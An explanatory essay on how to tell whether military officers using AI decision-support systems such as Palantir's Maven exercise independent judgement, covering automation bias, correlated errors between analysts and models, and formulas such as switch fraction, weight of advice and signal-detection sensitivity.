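# Measuring independent human judgement in military decision-support systems

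## Decision-support systems and the people who decide with them

A military decision-support system is software that filters information, ranks options or recommends actions, and leaves a person free to accept or reject its output. Armed forces use these systems to sort intelligence, propose targets and draft plans. Unlike an autonomous weapon, which can select and attack a target without anyone's approval, a decision-support system still requires a person to approve. A guest on the PBS programme *Amanpour and Company* questioned how much oversight this provides, given that operators may approve targets through a screen that resembles a game or a chatbot.

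Military rules commonly require a person to exercise judgement over the use of force, but it is less clear whether anyone can measure that judgement. The log can look the same whether an officer checks a recommendation before agreeing with it or agrees without checking. Stress, time pressure, screen design and the expectations of superiors may all lead officers to agree without checking.

Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, separates descriptive, predictive and prescriptive uses of software. Descriptive software collects and arranges data, for example by merging drone video and radar tracks on a map. Predictive software uses patterns in past data to estimate what comes next, such as where a supply column will be tomorrow. Prescriptive software recommends a course of action. This distinction matters because users know they can refuse a recommendation,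 but they may take a map as fact and never think to ask what it leaves out.

### The systems in use

The Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, is the main American platform. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, the version at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. The number of users is less certain. CSIS starts from a reported 20,000 in May 2025 and estimates about 80,000, apparently by applying Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

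*US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands, including reserves, in October 2026, having already replaced its manual situation reports with a Maven application. It also cites officials as saying that US forces used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours. The Pentagon's AI chief says the platform has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). An analyst who compared printouts from separate terminals saw each source by itself. When the sources are merged on a single map, a cross-check may amount to looking at the same picture twice, though analysts can still open the separate feeds.

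Maven users can also ask questions in ordinary language using a large language model, so far Anthropic's Claude, which can look for patterns across thousands of detections. In 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic over the terms of use, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which obliges vendors to remove Claude from their Pentagon products. CSIS could not yet tell which model would replace it. What analysts have learned about when Claude makes mistakes may not apply to its replacement.

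The best-known Israeli systems are Lavender and the Gospel. Yuval Abraham, writing in +972 Magazine in April 2024, described Lavender as a system that marks individuals in Gaza as suspected militants, while the Gospel proposes buildings and other structures as targets. The Israeli army disputes parts of that account. Ukraine's Delta is more descriptive, as it puts drone video, satellite images and reports from units on one shared map. Maven, the American system, is the main example here because Palantir has published demonstrations of it, whereas much of what outsiders know about the Israeli systems comes from journalists and their informants.

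Decision support is also used in planning. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, software that continuously scans intelligence and turns it into options for commanders within seconds, while people select the targets. According to an article on the defence site War on the Rocks, an AI system tested at Nellis Air Force Base in 2025 built courses of action in under a minute with 97 percent viability, compared with roughly 19 minutes and 48 percent for human planners. A vendor had cleaned and arranged the data beforehand, and the exercise lasted only two weeks, so the figures can't be assumed to hold for a headquarters working with bad data. Experienced operators still had to catch hidden assumptions in some of the plans. The article describes the officer's job as shifting from building the analysis to questioning it. Officers who haven't built a plan of their own have less to check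 the analysis against.

### One target, from sensor to strike

Suppose a drone films a truck carrying a rocket launcher under a tarpaulin, parked beside a warehouse. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how soldiers handle such a target in the exercises where the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven. They find it, identify it, locate it, filter out targets they may not lawfully attack, set priorities, assign a unit and fire.

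People shape the result before the drone takes off by choosing the data feeds, labelling the images used to train the detection model, and defining what counts as a target. These choices are also judgements, and someone who later looks at the screen cannot easily undo them.

The detection model then draws a yellow box around the truck, and an analyst confirms or rejects the label. Here the analyst can judge from the picture whether the shape under the tarpaulin looks like a launcher, and whether another sensor would confirm this. CSIS credits Maven with making this validation quick. The box also steers the analyst's attention, because nothing marks a second truck that the model missed.

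To identify and locate the truck, staff combine the video with other material, such as an intercepted radio call and a satellite image from that morning. The software shows it all on one map. Someone could still ask whether the call came from this truck and whether it has moved since the image was taken.

The legal filter comes next. Blue outlines on the Maven screen mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. The absence of an outline shows only that nobody has recorded a protected site there. A person can ask who works in the warehouse and whether a strike would kill them.

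Staff also decide which of the confirmed targets matters most, and may judge that the truck can wait. If the truck can't wait, a tool called the AI Asset Tasking Recommender proposes which weapon should strike it, and the user compares the options by time to strike, distance and fuel. An officer might prefer a lower-ranked option, such as a smaller bomb, to reduce the risk to the people in the warehouse, which the ranking may not take into account.

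Finally, the request goes up the chain of command to the commander, who can approve it, refuse it or send it back for another look. It arrives as a finished package, with a labelled vehicle and its position, a cleared location and a chosen weapon. To judge the truck itself, the commander has to recheck work that others have finished, and the truck may drive off in the meantime. After the strike, analysts examine the damage and can store their assessment in Maven. This may be the only time anyone learns whether the yellow box identified the vehicle correctly.

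This commander is usually described as "in the loop", because the attack needs a person's authorisation. A person "on the loop" supervises a system that can attack by itself, and may have only a short time to veto an attack. "Off the loop" means that no person takes part. Bode warns that a human in the loop can reassure everyone without affecting the decision, and that attention to the final step distracts from the earlier ones. People may be removed from those earlier steps altogether. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, announced that by June 2026 Maven would begin sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence, in remarks that SoylentNews reproduced. If the plan went ahead, a commander would be wrong to assume that an analyst had already looked at such a report.

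How much judgement people can exercise depends on how much time they have. Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, says that before staff had such software, they spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. By his account, Maven could give people more time to think. The 18th Airborne Corps used the gain to work faster with fewer people. Probasco reports that about 20 people matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff, and that army leaders want units to make 1,000 decisions an hour to choose or dismiss targets. If 20 people shared those decisions equally, each decision would get 72 seconds. The strikes on Iran covered 2,000 targets in 96 hours, or about 21 an hour, which is well below 1,000 but counts only strikes. Nobody can work out how long anyone spent on a target without knowing how many recommendations were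 rejected and how many people reviewed them.

CSIS says that Maven speeds up targeting without sacrificing rigour or judgement, but its evidence covers only speed and headcount. Those figures would be the same whether the 20 people counted had checked every target or none. Outcomes do not establish the claim either, since *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that the system's early use in Somalia reduced harm.

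### Terms for what people do with advice

Everyday speech runs together several things that researchers keep apart.

*Reliance* is a behaviour, the observable use of a system's output in reaching a decision. The analyst who confirms the yellow box because the model drew it has relied on the detection. *Trust* is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. An officer may say in a survey that she distrusts Maven and still confirm every box on a night shift because she has no time to do anything else. Researchers would need both her survey answers and a log of her clicks to see that she relies on a system she distrusts.

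*Automation bias* means giving a system's output more weight than it deserves. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, as when the analyst confirms a launcher although the video shows a bundle of irrigation pipes. They make errors of omission when they miss something the system did not flag, such as the second truck with no box around it. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes the bias as overreliance that persists despite contrary evidence. Bode adds that it grows under pressure and stress, which are normal in war.

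People can also make the opposite error, *algorithm aversion*, which is rejecting a system's advice when they should have accepted it. A battery commander who has seen the model misclassify a tractor as a tank may ignore its next warning, even though that warning is correct.

*Calibration* is the match between how much a person relies on a system and how often the system is right in that situation. Probasco reports that soldiers noticed a detection algorithm did worse when the weather shifted, and worked with the developers to improve it. A soldier who knows about this weakness and checks the algorithm's detections more closely when the weather shifts is well calibrated.

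Relying less on a system is therefore not always better. Kahn gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier because the flight computer sets the angle for a safe departure and manual correction makes a crash more likely. The pilots show good judgement by deferring to the computer, but their case is easy because launches resemble one another and a failed launch is obvious. The truck beside the warehouse may be unlike any earlier truck, and if the strike kills the wrong people, the analyst who confirmed the box may never find out. People who do not learn of a system's errors have little basis for calibrating their reliance on it.

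### What an approval shows

A 2023 Pentagon directive requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A Pentagon memo of January 2026 apparently removed this requirement, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). The phrase does not specify how anyone would know whether the judgement took place. Five witnesses discussed this problem on 16 September 2026 at *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission in the US House of Representatives.

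Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," Military Times reported. She argued that the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation, and cited Ukraine, where AI has cut decisions from hours to minutes. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA said that at such speed it becomes difficult to establish whether any meaningful human discernment occurred before a strike. Their testimony describes conditions in which an outsider could not tell whether people were approving targets without scrutiny, but it does not prove that they were.

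Better records would help, but only to a point. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, urged lawmakers to ask whether people can audit a system's decisions afterwards. He also warned that a small change in input may produce quite different outputs from a statistical system, and that investigators may be unable to reconstruct how a complex system produced a recommendation. In that case, they might not be able to tell what the analyst had reason to believe, even from a complete log of clicks.

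Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace wanted the Pentagon to collect data from operations and review whether AI-assisted systems had identified their targets correctly. He cautioned against blaming the software for everything, since commanders decide beforehand how much civilian harm they will accept. Such reviews would measure how often the person and the model together were right, but not how much the person contributed, because an analyst who confirms every target the model identifies is right exactly as often as the model.

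Mysyshyn proposed tests under realistic time pressure that would also check whether operators can interrupt a system. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that current evaluations of AI models reveal little about how people use them under stress in a military hierarchy. A House bill of July 2026 would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). A second source would leave investigators something to inspect, unless verification came to mean only pressing another button.

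The commission had opened its hearing with a case that involved no AI. In Kirkuk in 2004, the American squad leader Nick Ellison came upon two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and ordered his soldiers to hold fire. The men were brothers of a bridegroom, shooting in celebration. Ellison's judgement is easy to recognise because he had information of his own and it changed what he did. When an analyst examines a recommendation carefully and then agrees with it, nothing visible changes. What would someone have to observe, before an approval, during it or across hundreds of them, to tell whether an analyst examined the yellow box or only clicked on it?

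## What independent judgement means, and what it is not

Suppose software labels a truck in an image by drawing a box around it, and two analysts confirm the label. One studied the shape under the tarpaulin and asked for an infrared image, while the other clicked because the box was there. Most people would say that only the first analyst judged independently, but they might mean that she controlled her own reasoning, that the software's label didn't settle her answer, or that she would catch the software's mistakes. Each of these implies a different definition of independence, and an analyst can satisfy one and fail another.

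### Control over one's own reasoning

Bradley Boyd and a co-author wrote about *cognitive autonomy* in an article on human-centred warfare for The Republic Journal. According to the co-author's later piece for Stanford FSI, *Who Holds the Reins?*, they defined it as a by-product of factors such as conceiving one's own goals and controlling the choice architecture. Choice architecture means which options and facts a person sees, in what order and with what default.

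The essay separates independent judgement from agency, which is control over actions. An officer who can choose whether to press a button has agency. But if her reasoning came from somewhere else, the essay argues, she can't claim the decision as her own. Software that controls the number and variety of options could steer people "towards choices we might not have independently made", often without their noticing.

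Suppose the tasking software offers three bombs for striking the truck, and the officer picks the smallest to spare the workers in the warehouse. The list didn't include waiting until the workers go home. If that option never occurred to her, she has lost some autonomy, even if she compared the three bombs carefully and chose freely among them.

Nobody has complete control over their choice architecture. Orders, doctrine and other people's intelligence summaries narrowed an officer's options long before AI did. The Stanford FSI paper accepts this, treats cognitive autonomy as a spectrum, and says that how much of it to keep is a normative judgement. That is reasonable, but it doesn't give an examiner a scale for measuring autonomy. She could count how often an officer opens a raw video feed or adds an option to the list, but an officer who knew about the count could do both for show.

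A related definition has a similar gap. The second part of *Losing the Loop*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies (INSS) at the US National Defense University, defines meaningful human involvement as the sustained ability to understand, allow, challenge or override a system's outputs. An inspector could check much of this by asking whether the officer has the training, the time and a working override. But people don't always use their abilities, so these checks would reveal little about whether the officer used hers in Tuesday night's strike.

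### What would have changed the conclusion

Another approach is to ask a counterfactual question: would the person have reached a different conclusion if the machine's output had been different? Suppose the video of the truck stayed the same, but the software labelled it a civilian lorry. If the analyst's answer changed, it depended on the label. Nobody can rerun a past decision, but experimenters can show the same video with different labels to comparable analysts and see how often their answers differ.

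Taken strictly, though, this test is too demanding, because an analyst who never let the model's label change her mind would be ignoring good evidence. Suppose the detection model is right 95 percent of the time, whichever kind of truck is in the image. An analyst who sees only a blur and gives a launcher a 50 percent chance should become 95 percent sure when the model labels it a launcher. If she can see what look like irrigation pipes and gives a launcher only a 1 percent chance, the same label should raise that to about 16 percent. The label is enough to settle the first case but not the second.

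So we also need a second test, in which the label stays the same and the truck changes. If the tarpaulin had covered pipes and the model had still reported a launcher, would the analyst have noticed? Together, the two tests suggest a usable definition. *Cognitive independence*, or independent judgement, is the degree to which a person's conclusion rests on their own reasons and checks, and would have changed if those reasons had, whatever the machine said. The analyst can learn from the machine and still judge independently, as long as her own checks could have overturned the result.

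### Errors that do not coincide

We can also assess independence from an analyst's mistakes alone, without considering how she thinks. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) does this for software security, where AI models from one family may both write a program and check it for flaws. It treats independence as a property of the writer and checker as a pair, so the same checker can be independent of one writer but fail together with another. By the same reasoning, an analyst who was good at catching one model's mistakes might do worse with its replacement.

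The probability that both members of a pair fail on the same case is

P(both fail) = P(machine fails) × P(person fails) + covariance

The covariance measures how much their failures tend to occur together, and is zero when they are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that the machine and the analyst each mistake 10 percent of civilian objects for military targets, and that a strike goes ahead only if both make the mistake. If their errors are independent, both misidentify 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent of civilian objects. If the correlation between their errors is instead 0.5, the covariance is that correlation times the two standard deviations. Each error either happens or doesn't, so its standard deviation is the square root of 0.1 × 0.9, and the covariance is 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.045. Adding this to the 1 percent raises the probability that both fail to 5.5 percent.

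Among 1,000 civilian objects, the machine misses 100. An analyst whose errors are independent of the machine's catches 90 of those, while one whose errors are correlated with the machine's catches 45. Both analysts have an overall error rate of 10 percent, so testing each one alone would not reveal this difference.

The analyst's errors can correlate with the machine's even if she has never seen its output, because some objects are harder for both to recognise. Suppose 182 of the 1,000 objects are hard, such as a school in a former barracks, and the rest are easy. The machine and the analyst each miss 55 percent of the hard ones and none of the easy ones, and neither knows the other's answers. Each misses about 100 objects, and about 55 of these are the same, which gives the correlation of 0.5. Ghanem takes this mechanism from Eckhardt and Lee, who modelled it for separately written computer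 programs. Knight and Leveson later tested 27 programs that people had written independently to the same specification, and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict.

Uncorrelated errors don't prove judgement either. An analyst who tosses a coin misses half of all civilian objects, but her errors are unrelated to the machine's. The machine misses 10 percent, so together they let through 0.1 × 0.5 = 5 percent, slightly fewer than the machine and the careful but correlated analyst. She also rejects half of the genuine targets. Counting shared errors helps predict how many mistakes a pair will let through, but finding out whether the analyst had reasons for her decision requires asking what would have changed her mind.

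### Things that resemble independence

*Accuracy* is the easiest thing to confuse with independent judgement. An analyst who accepts every label is as accurate as the model, and may well be more accurate than a colleague who examines every truck unaided. *From Reliability to Fit* (C. Anthony Pfaff, 2026) repeats an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because a system that often fails keeps its users alert. If they are right, the combined accuracy of people and machine could rise for years while the people contributed less and less.

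*Disagreement* is just as misleading. If all 40 recommendations on a shift are correct, an analyst who examines every one should reject none. Her override rate, the share of recommendations she rejects or changes, would be zero, the same as that of a colleague who approved all 40 without reading them.

Asking people how sure they are doesn't help much in measuring independent judgement. *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026) describes a Wharton business school study that gave people an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. They followed its wrong answers about three-quarters of the time, and reported more confidence in their answers even after it had misled them. The participants were ordinary users, not soldiers, but the result is a good reason not to accept an officer's certainty as evidence that she checked the system's output.

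*Authority* is the power to decide, and an officer can hold it without exercising judgement. The first part of INSS's *Losing the Loop* describes operators who keep that power but have less time to reflect because of the pace of operations, and whose system ranks, frames and narrows what they know.

An analyst's *trust* in a system also doesn't determine whether the analyst judges independently. Pfaff distinguishes trust from trustworthiness, the properties of a system that would justify trusting it. An analyst may trust a trustworthy model and still check its labels out of habit, as pilots run through checklists on aircraft they trust.

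### Four officers

An officer can agree with the software and still judge independently. Suppose the software identifies an object under a tarpaulin as a launcher. The officer asks for the drone to circle, sees launch rails under the edge of the tarpaulin, and approves. Her decision rests on her own check, and she would have refused if the second pass had shown pipes, so her judgement is independent by the counterfactual definition. She also chose what to look at.

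A record of the second pass would be better evidence of this than the officer's approval, but it would not be conclusive. She might have asked for the pass because the rules require one, then approved regardless of what it showed. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, describe automation bias as deference replacing judgement, and an officer can defer even after looking twice. An examiner would have to know what she does when the second look contradicts the label.

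An officer who thinks the software is dangerous refuses every recommendation. He would still have refused if the machine had recommended something else, so he scores perfectly on the simple counterfactual test. Because he approves nothing, he also never repeats the machine's error when it mistakes a civilian object for a target. He would be the most independent officer in the headquarters under two of the definitions. But he would also refuse if the launcher were in plain view and firing. He isn't exercising judgement about the truck, because no evidence would change his answer.

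A contrarian who always concludes the opposite of what the software reports has an override rate of 100 percent. His judgement is still not independent, because the software's report determines every conclusion he reaches.

*Black Box Warfare*, a study whose abstract Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, gave 2,015 Israeli military personnel a replica of a targeting system and found strong algorithm aversion, especially in scenarios with high collateral damage. But refusing more often when civilians are nearby can also be sound judgement, because a wrong strike there does more harm, so refusals alone don't establish aversion.

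An officer sees only the twelve images that a decision-support system has selected. He studies each one and reasons correctly from them that a warehouse is a weapons store. The system ranked a thirteenth image, which shows children standing at the gate, too low to show him. Different images would have led him to a different conclusion.

This officer judges the recommendation independently, but only from the material the system selected. The Stanford FSI paper considers meaningful oversight plausible when people keep inputs of their own, and possibly illusory when they rely on the same inputs as the machine. A 2026 War on the Rocks article calls this problem the triage trap and distinguishes it from automation bias because some options are never shown to the person deciding. An analyst can find a truck the software failed to mark by looking more closely at the video, but an officer shown twelve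 images cannot find one the system left out by studying those twelve. The article blames institutions more than software, since doctrine, command climate and evaluation criteria determine whether people treat judgement as a duty or a hindrance.

The shared input can also be a rule. Ghanem notes that an error in a specification passes every check that people or programs make against that specification. If someone defines a hostile vehicle as any truck that stops at a certain warehouse, the machine and the officer can both apply the definition correctly and wrongly classify a bakery truck as hostile.

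A commander who doesn't use decision-support software herself can still be influenced by it through her staff. Suppose she dislikes the software and has it switched off in her office. Her intelligence officer, operations officer and planner each ask the same model about a truck, and an hour later all three tell her it is a launcher.

Commanders depend on staff because nobody can absorb all the information alone. *The Machine Staff*, in War on the Rocks, explains that each staff section holds part of the information and gives the commander its judgement, and that AI has begun to do this work. The commander takes three matching briefings as corroboration. If three advisers were each wrong 10 percent of the time, independently of one another, all three would be wrong together in one case in 1,000. If all three repeat a model that is wrong 10 percent of the time, they are wrong together in one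 case in ten. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat call this kind of dependence algorithmic monoculture, and warn that it removes the diversity of thought that lets people recognise what a shared model can't.

The commander would sincerely deny that a machine had influenced her. But if the model's output had been different, her staff would have briefed her differently, and she would probably have made a different decision. A test that covered only what the commander saw and clicked on her own screen would miss this influence.

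### Pfaff's rival view

If a commander's judgement depends this much on her staff and their tools, it may be a mistake to measure it separately. Pfaff, a retired US Army colonel and philosopher who directs the Army War College's research department, takes a similar view. *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), a monograph published that August, argues that AI redistributes thinking across a network of people, models, data, interfaces and institutions. On this view, evaluators should assess how well the whole network fits the environment in which it has to fight.

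Pfaff builds on Edwin Hutchins's study of navigation aboard ship. Several sailors take bearings, read instruments and mark charts, and their combined work gives the ship's position, which none of them computes alone. Similarly, someone who multiplies two three-digit numbers on paper relies on the paper for what they couldn't hold in their head. Targeting spreads the work much further, and Pfaff counts 26 roles in the army's targeting manual. He has some sympathy for the philosophers Ronald Giere and Barton Moffatt, who hold that such a system can produce knowledge although only people can possess it. But he points out that people in older systems could at least understand the rules they were following, which is often not possible with a neural network.

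He also has a good argument against relying on error rates. He borrows a distinction between puzzles, which have a right answer, and mysteries, which more data may never settle. Whether the truck carries a launcher is a puzzle, because someone can go and look. What the enemy commander intends is a mystery. A plan may fail even though it was the best one available, or succeed even though it rested on a spurious correlation. This makes it hard to define independence by errors that don't coincide, because nobody can count coinciding errors without knowing the right answers. The 10 percent in the worked example makes sense for civilian objects but has no obvious counterpart for plans of attack.

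Pfaff therefore proposes three groups of measures.

*Representational fit* concerns whether the system shows its users current, relevant information at the right level of detail and takes in new sources as the fight changes, without using so much power or radio traffic that the enemy can find the headquarters. Other measures cover whether the system makes its own uncertainty visible and whether people understand the situation better for using it. For detecting anomalies, Pfaff suggests a standard statistic, the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alerts that were real) and recall (the share of real anomalies that the system caught). If there were 20 real anomalies and the system raised 25 alerts, 15 of them real, precision would be 0.6, recall 0.75 and the F1 score about 0.67.

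*Inferential fit* concerns the explanations that people and machines reach together. In Pfaff's main example, a model flags a group of armoured vehicles that are dispersed too widely for a defence and too irregularly for an attack. Staff suspect a feint, or a formation protecting something valuable such as air defences. To score plausibility, they would list the competing hypotheses, including that nothing unusual is happening, and rate how far each explains, ignores or contradicts the evidence. They would also ask whether each hypothesis is consistent with itself and with what they already know, and whether it identifies the factors that matter now. They would then compare the combined result with the commander's threshold for acting, which depends on how much risk she accepts.

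*Adaptive fit*, which Pfaff calls output and adaptability fit, concerns decisions and what people learn from them. Good decisions are appropriate, correct, timely and consistent. He also asks whether the system updates its assessment of the situation when new information comes in, produces alternative courses of action and reconsiders its goals. Staff would rescore all the measures in every decision cycle and track the trend.

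This approach can detect problems that a test of one officer would miss. The thirteenth image is a failure of representation, and a staff that has stopped producing rival explanations because everyone asks the same model should score badly on reassessment. A headquarters could use such scores to decide whether to keep a system or rearrange the people around it. However, Pfaff only proposes these measures and reports no trial in which they predicted better decisions.

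The scores also depend on who gives them. Plausibility is based on ratings by human operators, and the system counts as intelligible when it leads to what commanders and staff "would judge to be effective action". People who have come to interpret the battlefield as the system presents it are likely to rate its explanations highly. The same problem affects *cognitive resonance*, which Pfaff adopts from Attila Márton Putnoki and Tamás Orosz. It expresses, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely a system's recommendations match the decision-maker's evolving preferences and expectations. A system could score close to 1 because it has learned to support a thoughtful officer, or because the officer has learned to expect whatever it recommends.

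Pfaff wants soldiers to question outputs, and he recommends that designers mark the points at which a person must intervene. But his measures don't test whether a particular person does either. If a commander who checks recommendations were replaced by one who approves them without checking, on a day when every recommendation happened to be right, the decisions would be as timely and correct as before, and the system's scores could stay the same.

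This matters because someone has to answer for the strike. Pfaff himself points out that if no single mind holds the knowledge, attributing it to a single commander is no longer straightforward. Holding commanders responsible for what they should have known could discourage them from using systems they can't fully understand. Holding them responsible only for what they could have known might allow a machine's opacity to excuse human failure. He doesn't resolve this problem. A good score for fit might show that the headquarters had sensible arrangements, but an investigator would still need to know whether the commander had grounds for approving this strike.

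Individuals are therefore still worth measuring, even though distributed thinking is a reason to look beyond them. The navigator on Hutchins's ship depends on other people's bearings, but it still makes sense to ask whether he would notice a bearing that wrongly placed the ship on land.

### What a valid measure would need

A test of independent judgement must vary the evidence and the machine's advice separately. When both support the same answer, an officer who checks the evidence responds the same way as one who simply accepts the advice, and the examiner cannot distinguish them however many such trials are run. Some trials must therefore contain a seeded error, a recommendation that the examiner knows to be wrong. Others must contain correct recommendations, or an officer who rejects everything will score best.

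Planted errors aren't enough to measure independent judgement. An analyst may easily catch a tractor that an instructor has labelled as a tank, and still make the same mistake as the model about a school in a former barracks. Ghanem proposes comparing how often the same checker misses the machine's own errors and errors planted independently. A measure of human judgement also needs both kinds of error.

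The examiner also needs to know what the person would have concluded alone. She can learn this from a first answer given before the recommendation appears, or from an unaided baseline, which is performance on the same kind of task without the system. Without either, she can't distinguish an analyst who follows the machine from one who finds the same pictures difficult.

Whether an officer judged alone depends on where the information came from. The examiner has to trace which material the software selected and which members of the staff consulted it. In some trials, the decisive fact should be outside that selection but available to the officer by asking. Otherwise, an officer who looks only at the twelve images the software selected will get full marks.

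When a plan or prediction has no known correct answer, an examiner can still change a premise and check whether the officer's conclusion changes with it. If she has endorsed a plan that depends on a bridge and then learns that the bridge is down, she should want a different plan even if the software still recommends the old one. This tests whether her conclusion depends on her reasons, and the examiner doesn't need to know which plan would have won.

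The result holds only for that person, that version of the system and those conditions, since changing any of them can change which errors coincide. A reliable result also requires enough trials. If each analyst from the worked example reviews ten unrelated civilian objects that the machine has missed, the one with independent errors will miss an average of one, and the one with correlated errors an average of between five and six. An examiner who flags anyone missing four or more would wrongly flag the first analyst about 1 percent of the time and wrongly pass the second about 10 percent of the time. Detecting smaller differences would require many more trials, which an officer on active duty may not have time for.

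Finally, the measure has to remain valid once officers know about it. If a headquarters rewards a high override rate, officers can raise theirs by rejecting good advice. If it rewards requests for a second image, they can request images they never open.

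## Formulas for measuring reliance and independence

Most formulas for reliance come from the *judge-advisor* design, an experiment in which a person, the judge, gives an answer, receives advice and then gives a final answer. Psychologists first used it to study how people take advice from one another. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) reports that studies with software as the advisor surged around 2020. In the example of the truck under the tarpaulin, an analyst would watch the video without the yellow box, answer "launcher" or "lorry", see the software's label and answer again.

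### What changes after the advice

The *agreement rate* is the share of final answers that match the system's. A headquarters needs only a log of recommendations and decisions to calculate it. But an analyst who would have said "launcher" anyway counts the same as one who copied the label. The override rate is one minus the agreement rate, so it has the same flaw. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a field study of students using ChatGPT, explains that researchers record an initial human answer to tell these cases apart.

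With a first answer on record, an examiner can calculate the *switch fraction*:

switch fraction = disagreements in which the person adopts the system's answer ÷ all disagreements

An evaluator can calculate the switch fraction without knowing the right answers, so a switch counts the same whether the analyst drops a wrong answer or a correct one.

When the answer is a number, people can move part of the way towards the advice. The *weight of advice* measures how far they move:

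weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

If an officer estimates that 10 people work in the warehouse, the system estimates 30 and she settles on 25, the weight is 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75. The weight is undefined when the advice equals her first answer, and it can be inflated when the two are close. If the system had estimated 11 and she had moved to 13, the weight would be 3. An average weight can also mislead, because it is 0.5 both for an officer who always moves halfway to the system's estimate and for one who accepts half of the estimates outright and ignores the rest.

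### Two officers with the same switch fraction

Suppose two officers each make 100 identifications, and the only possible answers are "launcher" and "lorry". Each officer's first answer differs from the system's 40 times. The system is right in 25 of these disagreements and the officer in 15.

| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| System right (25 cases): switched | 20 | 14 |
| System right: kept own answer | 5 | 11 |
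| Officer right (15 cases): switched | 6 | 12 |
| Officer right: kept own answer | 9 | 3 |
| Correct final answers out of 40 | 29 | 17 |

Both officers switched 26 times, so both have a switch fraction of 0.65. If they never abandon an answer that the system shares, both also have an agreement rate of 0.86. Always accepting the system's answer would have given 25 correct answers out of 40. Officer A did better than that, and officer B did worse.

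Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed two ratios that separate such officers, which *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) restates:

relative AI reliance = switches from a wrong answer to right advice ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

relative self-reliance = right answers kept against wrong advice ÷ all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

Officer A's relative AI reliance is 20 ÷ 25 = 0.80 and her relative self-reliance is 9 ÷ 15 = 0.60. Officer B's ratios are 0.56 and 0.20. An examiner needs both ratios because an officer can get a perfect score for self-reliance by refusing all advice, or for AI reliance by accepting all of it.

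It is also useful to add AI reliance and self-reliance together. Someone who switches at random has an expected sum of 1, however often they switch. If they switch 70 percent of the time, for example, their AI reliance is about 0.7 and their self-reliance about 0.3. Officer A's sum is 1.40, so she could partly tell good advice from bad. Officer B's sum is 0.76, so he was more likely to switch when the system was wrong than when it was right, and would have done better switching at random.

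These ratios come close to what researchers usually mean by *appropriate reliance*. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, describes it as telling correct advice from incorrect and acting on the difference. But the ratios can't be calculated without the right answers, which are often missing after a real strike. They also ignore the 60 cases in which the officer and the system agreed from the start, so neither ratio would change if both mistook a school for a barracks in six of those cases.

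The number of useful cases is also small, since only 15 of the 100 identifications tested self-reliance. If the two officers were equally good at keeping right answers, a gap as wide as 9 against 3 out of 15 would still occur by chance about 6 percent of the time. The problem grows as systems improve. If a system errs once in 100 cases, an officer has at most one chance to resist an error, so an examiner would have to add deliberate errors.

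### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory can measure what a person adds without asking them for a first answer. It treats each image as having a single value, such as how much the shape resembles a launcher. The values for launchers and lorries form two overlapping bell curves, and launchers tend to have higher values. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the peaks of the curves in standard deviations. The *threshold* is the value above which the person says "launcher".

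An examiner can estimate both from the hit rate, which is the share of launchers that the person calls launchers, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of lorries that the person calls launchers:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

threshold = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. An officer with a hit rate of 84 percent and a false-alarm rate of 16 percent has a d′ of about 2 and a threshold of 0. A colleague with rates of 98 and 50 percent also has a d′ of about 2, but his threshold is about −1. He tells the vehicles apart about as well as the first officer but needs less evidence before he says "launcher".

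To measure the system's influence, the examiner calculates the threshold separately for each label. For example, if an officer's hit and false-alarm rates are 98 and 50 percent when the system's label is "launcher", and 50 and 2 percent when it is "lorry", his threshold moves from about −1 to about +1, a shift of 2. A shift of zero would mean he ignored the label. If half the images show launchers, both kinds of error are equally bad and the system is right 87 percent of the time, the best shift for him would be about 1.9, so he would be giving the label roughly the right weight.

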